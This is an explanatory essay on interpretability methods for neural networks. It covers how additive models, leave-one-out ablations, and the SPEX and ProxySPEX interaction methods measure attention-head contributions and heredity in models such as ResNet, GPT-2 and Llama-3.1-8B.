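In ResNet-50, the additive predictions had an average correlation of 0.65 with the actual margins on new random sets, compared with only 0.34 for predictions made by adding up leave-one-out effects. Squaring these figures suggests that the fitted model explained roughly 40 percent of the variation and leave-one-out effects about 12 percent. Some of the unexplained variation could come from error in estimating so many coefficients, so it doesn't directly measure interactions.

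The gap between 0.65 and 0.34 matters more for heredity. Removing a filter from a network that has already lost 5 percent of its filters can have a different effect from removing it from the intact network. So an additive model can predict well even when its coefficients don't match leave-one-out effects. How well it predicts also depends on the ablation rate. In ResNet-18, the correlation for a model fitted at 10 percent ablation fell from 0.74 at that rate to 0.68 at 15 percent.

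Shah and colleagues acknowledge that a linear model is misspecified for a network full of nonlinear interactions, and they treat its accuracy as an empirical finding. They also found that additive models were predictive for two language models, GPT-2 and Phi-2. The components they used were much smaller than heads, mostly single rows of weight matrices in GPT-2 and blocks of ten such rows in Phi-2.

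### What an additive search passes over

The assumption fails most seriously when heads can replace each other. If two heads are interchangeable, ablating one lowers the score only in runs that also ablate the other. If ablating both lowered the score by 50 points, each head's coefficient at a 2 percent ablation rate would be about 1 point, well below those of the maths heads. Most sets of 100 runs would never ablate the two together, and the coefficients would then be zero. With three interchangeable heads, each head's averaged effect would be 0.04 percent of the drop from ablating all three.

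In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019), Michel, Levy and Neubig removed heads from a transformer that translates English into French, and their results suggest that such groups exist. Removing a single head made a statistically significant difference for only eight of the 96 self-attention heads in the encoder, the part that reads the English sentence, and in four of those eight cases the translation improved.

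Predictions made by adding the effects of single removals can fail badly. Michel and colleagues measured the effect of removing each of the encoder's 96 self-attention heads on BLEU, a score that compares a translation with human ones. The intact model scores 36.05. Adding all 96 effects gives a predicted rise of about 2.5 points if all the heads are removed. The largest drop that addition can predict, from removing only the heads whose single removal lowered the score, is 2.6 points. Yet when Michel and colleagues removed 80 percent of these heads, the score fell by about 6 points, to around 30.

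These heads therefore contribute more jointly than single ablations suggest, so they are redundant as defined here. In a later account of the work, *Are sixteen heads really better than one?*, Michel (2020) writes that removing heads throughout the model would probably have a compounding effect. The researchers ranked all the translation model's heads by a gradient-based estimate of importance and could remove 20 percent before the score fell noticeably. For BERT, a language model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the limit was 40 percent. Beyond these limits, performance dropped sharply in both models.

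Sparsity also changed during training. In the first two passes over the data, a smaller translation model lost performance roughly in proportion to the number of heads removed. From the tenth pass on, the model kept 85 to 90 percent of its original score with up to 40 percent of its heads removed. The differences in importance between heads therefore emerged early in training, but not immediately.

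Many more heads can be removed when the ones to keep are chosen jointly. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) learned gates for all the encoder heads of an English–Russian translation model together and removed 38 of 48, losing only 0.15 BLEU. The last heads removed had specialised roles, often recognisable linguistic ones. This is stronger evidence for sparsity than finding that many heads can be removed one at a time without harm, because the ten remaining encoder heads were enough to keep almost all of the translation quality.

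Bair and colleagues' heads do not pass that test. When the researchers kept the heads found for a task and ablated most of the others, the model performed poorly. They describe the heads as necessary but not sufficient. Removing one of these heads from a nearly intact network hurts performance, but much of the necessary processing happens elsewhere, so counting them does not estimate how many components a skill uses.

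One way to guard against missed components is to test the rest of the network after a search. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, developed such a check for attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of swapping in each component's value from another prompt. They compared it with several methods based on patching groups:

- **Subsampling** patches random sets, then compares the average effect of sets that include a component with the average of those that don't.
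- **Blocks** patches fixed groups and examines the members of the most influential groups first.
- **Hierarchical** search does the same with groups nested inside larger groups.

All three assume that the effect of a group is roughly the sum of its members' effects. In Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, attribution patching found the most important components with fewer runs than any of the three. But it misses some components. For example, a component's direct effect on the output can nearly cancel its effect through later layers, and small errors in the estimate can then hide the remaining effect.

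Kramár and colleagues therefore set aside the highest-ranked components and patch random subsets of the rest. From the results they calculate an upper limit, at a chosen confidence level, on the effect of any single component the search missed. This needs only modest compute when the researcher wants an average over many prompts, because each run can use a different prompt.

The limit itself depends on additivity. Suppose patching component A changes the response by a, patching B changes it by b, and patching both adds an interaction c. If the random subsets include each component with probability p, subsampling estimates A's effect as a + pc, so the error, pc, grows with both the interaction and the patching rate. For two interchangeable components, a and b are zero and the estimate is pc, which is small when p is small. The check would correctly show that neither component matters much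 alone, but it would miss the pair.

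## Fitting interactions among 96 heads of Llama-3.1-8B

An additive search can miss heads that replace each other because it has no terms for interactions and rarely ablates the same two heads together. A case study in *ProxySPEX* (Butler et al.) avoids both problems but covers only a small part of the network. It analyzes three groups of layers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct separately (layers 1–3, 14–16 and 30–32, counting from one), each with 96 heads. The response variable is accuracy on the high-school US history questions in MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam.

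The experiment used 5,000 runs for each group of 96 heads. Each run set the outputs of a random subset of the group to zero and left heads outside the group intact. Each head in the group had a one-half probability of being zeroed, so any given pair was ablated together in about 1,250 runs. The 5,000 runs took about two and a half hours on a single GPU.

The three groups contain only 2.6 percent of the model's 523,776 pairs of heads. They don't include the pair of maths heads that appeared to interact in Bair and colleagues' study, because head 15.13 is in the middle group but head 16.21 is one layer beyond it.

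### Adding heredity to SPEX

ProxySPEX builds on an earlier method, SPEX. *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) explains that SPEX assumes few interactions matter and that those that do involve few features. SPEX chooses ablations that combine many possible interactions into each measurement, then uses decoding algorithms to separate them.

This is a deliberate use of aliasing. In the earlier four-run experiment, the contrast for A was the sum of A's main effect and the BC interaction. If nearly all effects are zero, few such sums contain more than one large effect, and comparing sums that mix the effects differently can identify it. With 100 features, SPEX needs about 20,000 runs to learn interactions of up to five features, although there are about 79 million sets of five or fewer.

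ProxySPEX adds the assumption of heredity, which Butler calls hierarchy. Effect hierarchy, though, is closer to SPEX's assumption that important interactions involve few features. In a December 2025 conference poster, Butler and co-authors reported that ProxySPEX matched SPEX with 6.7 to 12.8 times fewer runs in tests on words and image patches.

### From random subsets to a list of heads

The method has five steps:

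1. Run the model with random subsets of heads and record the accuracy.
2. Fit gradient boosted trees to the results. A decision tree asks whether one head is intact, and each answer leads to another question or to a predicted accuracy. Boosting adds hundreds or thousands of trees, each fitted to the errors that the previous ones left.
3. Convert the trees into Fourier coefficients and keep the largest.
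4. Re-estimate those coefficients by regression on the original runs, if this reduces the error in cross-validation.
5. Find the set of heads, of a chosen size, with the highest predicted accuracy.

The trees serve as a cheap proxy for the language model, hence the method's name.

Step 3 is exact for any given tree. Take the earlier example in which the response is 4 with heads A and B intact, 2 with only A, 1 with only B and 1 with neither. A tree can reproduce this by asking about A first. If A is ablated, it predicts 1. If A is intact, it asks about B and predicts 2 or 4. The conversion starts at the end of the tree and works back:

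- The question about B gives a mean of 3 and a coefficient for B of (2 − 4)/2 = −1.
- The other branch has a mean of 1 and no coefficient for B. Averaging the two branches gives F(∅) = (1 + 3)/2 = 2 and F({B}) = (0 − 1)/2 = −0.5.
- Half the difference between the branches gives the coefficients that include A: F({A}) = (1 − 3)/2 = −1 and F({A, B}) = (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5.

These are the same four coefficients as before. A tree with a maximum depth of three can only produce interactions among three heads or fewer. Butler and co-authors tried maximum depths of three and five, as well as trees with no depth limit.

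Interactions matter in step 5 because a head's value depends on which other heads remain. Suppose heads A and B are interchangeable and together contribute 1 as long as either is present, while C always adds 0.3. The averaged main effects are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3. If only two heads can stay, an additive model keeps A and B, for a response of 1, while a model with the interaction keeps C and either A or B, for a response of 1.3. When there are many coefficients, ProxySPEX chooses the heads by solving an integer program, an optimisation problem whose variables take whole-number values.

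### Pruning results

Butler and co-authors compared ProxySPEX with the Lasso, which fits additive effects, and with the best of 5,000 random subsets of the required size. They chose the heads using one set of questions and tested the pruned model on another. ProxySPEX gave the highest test accuracy in all nine comparisons. The poster marks these gains:

| Heads kept | Layers 1–3 | Layers 14–16 | Layers 30–32 |
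|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | +11% | +6% | +1% |
| 66% | +2% | +1% | +3% |
| 83% | +4% | +5% | +3% |

The labels give the size of each gain but not the baseline, so the gains are not necessarily over the Lasso. The smallest are one to three questions in a hundred on a single exam subject. Butler and colleagues also report that pruning can raise accuracy above that of the intact model, so some heads lower accuracy on these questions, at least in combination.

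Bair and colleagues found almost no difference between ProxySPEX and their additive search, but they removed only five heads from the whole model. Here ProxySPEX removed between 16 and 48 heads from three consecutive layers. Removing many heads at once gives interactions more opportunity to affect the result.

### How much of the variance comes from interactions

The squared Fourier coefficients show how much of the predicted variation in accuracy comes from single heads and how much from interactions. Butler and co-authors call this quantity spectral energy and divide it as follows:

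| Layers | Single heads | Interactions within a layer | Interactions across layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| 14–16 | 67% | 23% | 10% |
| 30–32 | 51% | 39% | 10% |

Single heads account for at least half the energy in every group, which supports effect hierarchy. The support is stronger when we compare typical individual effects instead of totals. In the last group, 96 main effects share 51 percent of the energy, or about 0.53 percent each. Even if all the interaction energy came from pairs, the 4,560 possible pairs would average about 0.011 percent each. Effect size scales with the square root of energy, so the typical main effect is about seven times as large as the typical two-way interaction. The true ratio could be lower because the fit may miss real interactions and keeps only the largest coefficients.

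The combined share of interactions rises from 20 percent in the first group to 49 percent in the last. Interactions within a layer account for 39 of those 49 points, but single heads still have the largest share of the total. Butler and colleagues write that most of the contribution in later layers comes from interactions within a layer, which is true of the interaction energy but not of the total.

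These percentages also don't show how much accuracy varies in each group. If ablating heads in the last three layers hardly changes accuracy, interactions there could account for half of a small variation. The pruning results fit this possibility, since the largest gain was in the first group, where interactions have the smallest share, and no gain in the last group exceeded 3 percent.

One head backing up another does not easily explain the growth within layers, because heads in the same layer cannot respond to one another's removal. A head that compensates for the removal of a head in an earlier layer would produce an interaction across layers, and the cross-layer share stayed between 10 and 12 percent. However, a backup head outside the group could still affect how the effects of removing two heads in the same layer combine.

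Other possible causes are later MLP blocks, normalisation and the choice of accuracy as the response variable. Accuracy alone wouldn't favour pairs within a layer unless the most important heads were in the same layer. The ablation procedure in Butler's study also rescales each layer, which could make heads in the same layer interact if the rescaling depends on how many heads are ablated.

### The direct subset rate

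Butler and co-authors introduced the direct subset rate to measure heredity. They take the k largest Fourier coefficients and, for each one, remove one member of its set at a time. Each coefficient's score is the share of these smaller sets whose coefficients are also among the top k. The direct subset rate is the average score, and the empty set scores 1 by definition.

In their example, the four largest coefficients belong to ∅, {1}, {2} and {1, 3}. The sets {1} and {2} both score 1, because removing their only member leaves ∅, which is on the list. Removing 3 from {1, 3} leaves {1}, which is on the list, but removing 1 leaves {3}, which is not, so {1, 3} scores 1/2. The rate is

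(1 + 1 + 1 + 1/2)/4 = 7/8.

The only interaction in this example violates strong heredity, yet the rate is close to 1 because single features always score 1 when ∅ is on the list. If the top 20 coefficients were ∅, 15 single features and four pairs with no member among those 15, the rate would be 16/20, or 80 percent, although none of the pairs would satisfy even weak heredity.

Butler and co-authors found rates consistently above 80 percent, but for words in film reviews and for words and image patches in a captioning task, not for attention heads. By itself, such a rate could hide many violations. Two stricter measures in the appendix make the case stronger:

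- **Staircase rate** is the share of the top k sets that can be built up one feature at a time without leaving the list. This corresponds to weak heredity and was nearly 100 percent.
- **Strong hierarchy rate** is the share of the top k sets whose subsets are all on the list. This corresponds to strong heredity. It fell somewhat as k grew, but Butler and co-authors still read it as strong support.

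These rates come from SPEX fits that explained more than 90 percent of the variance. SPEX does not assume heredity, so the rates are fairly good evidence that important interactions among words usually have important parents.

All three rates use averaged effects, so three interchangeable words would score 100 percent on each rate, even though their effects measured from the intact sentence violate heredity.

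A brief search found no direct measurement of the subset rate for attention heads, neurons or layers. A small test could calculate it exactly from existing data, using either Quirke's ablations of every subset of five heads or the 1,024 settings of ten heads in GPT-2 small. But in both cases the experimenters chose the heads for their known effects or roles, which would tend to favour heredity.

### What boosted trees miss

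Calculating the rate from Butler's fits of the attention heads would not settle the question, because boosted trees find nested interactions more easily than others. Butler and co-authors showed this with two artificial functions. Both started from ten random sets of five features:

- In the **complete hierarchy**, each of the ten sets and all their subsets had random coefficients.
- In the **peak function**, only the ten five-way sets had coefficients, so every interaction lacked its parents.

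Boosted trees predicted the first function much better than the Lasso, random forests or neural networks, but they predicted the second poorly, even though it has far fewer coefficients.

This is because a tree chooses each split by how much it immediately improves the prediction. Suppose a model succeeds when exactly one of heads A and B is intact. Half the runs succeed whether A is intact or ablated, so splitting on A first is no more useful than splitting on one of the 94 irrelevant heads. If the tree happens to split on A, splitting on B then determines the outcome. For a pure five-way interaction of this kind, the tree must choose four relevant heads in a row by chance before a split improves the prediction.

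When both heads are needed, by contrast, half the runs with A intact succeed and none of the runs with A ablated do. Splitting on A immediately improves the tree's predictions, and the tree can then split on B.

The conversion to Fourier coefficients also tends to create nested effects. In the worked example, the tree split on B in only one branch, so B's single effect and its interaction with A were equal in size (0.5). The single effect vanishes only if another branch or another tree cancels it. Nested interactions in such a fit are therefore weak evidence that heredity holds in the network itself.

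If some heads interact without having main effects, this bias could cause the trees to miss those interactions, and the true share of energy from interactions would be higher than the fitted share. The pruning gains are less vulnerable to the bias because Butler and co-authors measured them by running the pruned model.

### Averages far from the intact model

The fitted coefficients describe the group of 96 heads when about half of them are ablated. About 95 percent of random subsets contain between 38 and 58 ablated heads. Half the group is only about 5 percent of all the heads in Llama-3.1-8B, which is similar to the highest ablation rate in Bair and colleagues' search, but here the ablated heads are all in three consecutive layers.

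The fit carries over to milder ablation to some extent. ProxySPEX still beat the other methods when keeping 83 percent of the heads, which means removing about 16, far fewer than in practically any of the 5,000 runs. Removing a single head is even further from the conditions in those runs, and the pruning test doesn't show that the model predicts leave-one-out effects.

The first group contains heads 1.29 and 1.31, both of which Bair and colleagues found essential for maths. If both were also essential for the history questions, only a quarter of the random subsets would leave the model able to answer. Their interaction, which is within the second layer, would then account for a third of the variance that the two heads produce. All interactions within layers had a fitted share of 8 percent, which suggests that accuracy on these questions did not depend so completely on this pair.

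An averaged effect can be misleading about an intact input, as an example from Butler and colleagues shows. GPT-4o mini answered a modified trolley problem correctly only 8 percent of the time. Shapley values, which average a feature's contribution over subsets of the other features, singled out the individual occurrences of "trolley", but replacing that word with synonyms hardly changed the answer. SPEX found an interaction among the two occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever". Replacing all four with synonyms reduced the failure rate to almost zero.

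### Staircase functions and training

There is also a theoretical reason to expect heredity. Consider the function

f = x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃,

where each x is +1 or −1. This is a staircase function, because each term adds one variable to the previous term. Every interaction has a smaller one below it, but x₂ and x₃ have no main effects, so the function satisfies weak heredity and not strong heredity.

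Butler and co-authors cite work by Abbe and colleagues on how neural networks learn staircase functions by using lower-order terms to learn higher-order ones. A network can learn x₁ first because x₁ alone is correlated with the answer. Once it responds to x₁, it can improve by also taking x₂ into account, and then x₃. It can't learn the product x₁x₂x₃ on its own this way, because none of the variables, alone or in pairs, is correlated with the answer. Tan and colleagues, whom Butler and co-authors also cite, proved that decision trees learn staircases for a similar reason.

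If training favours functions that models can learn in small steps, trained models should often show heredity among their inputs. This is consistent with the high staircase rates for words and image patches.

The argument does not transfer directly to attention heads, because heads are not variables in the training data. A network usually trains with every head present, so it never has to learn how its output should change when some are missing. A weaker version of the argument may still apply. Training adjusts a head according to how small changes in it affect the loss with the other heads held fixed, so a head with no influence in the current network gets no training signal. A useful head therefore probably affected the output at some stage of training, but its leave-one-out effect can shrink later if another head learns the same function.
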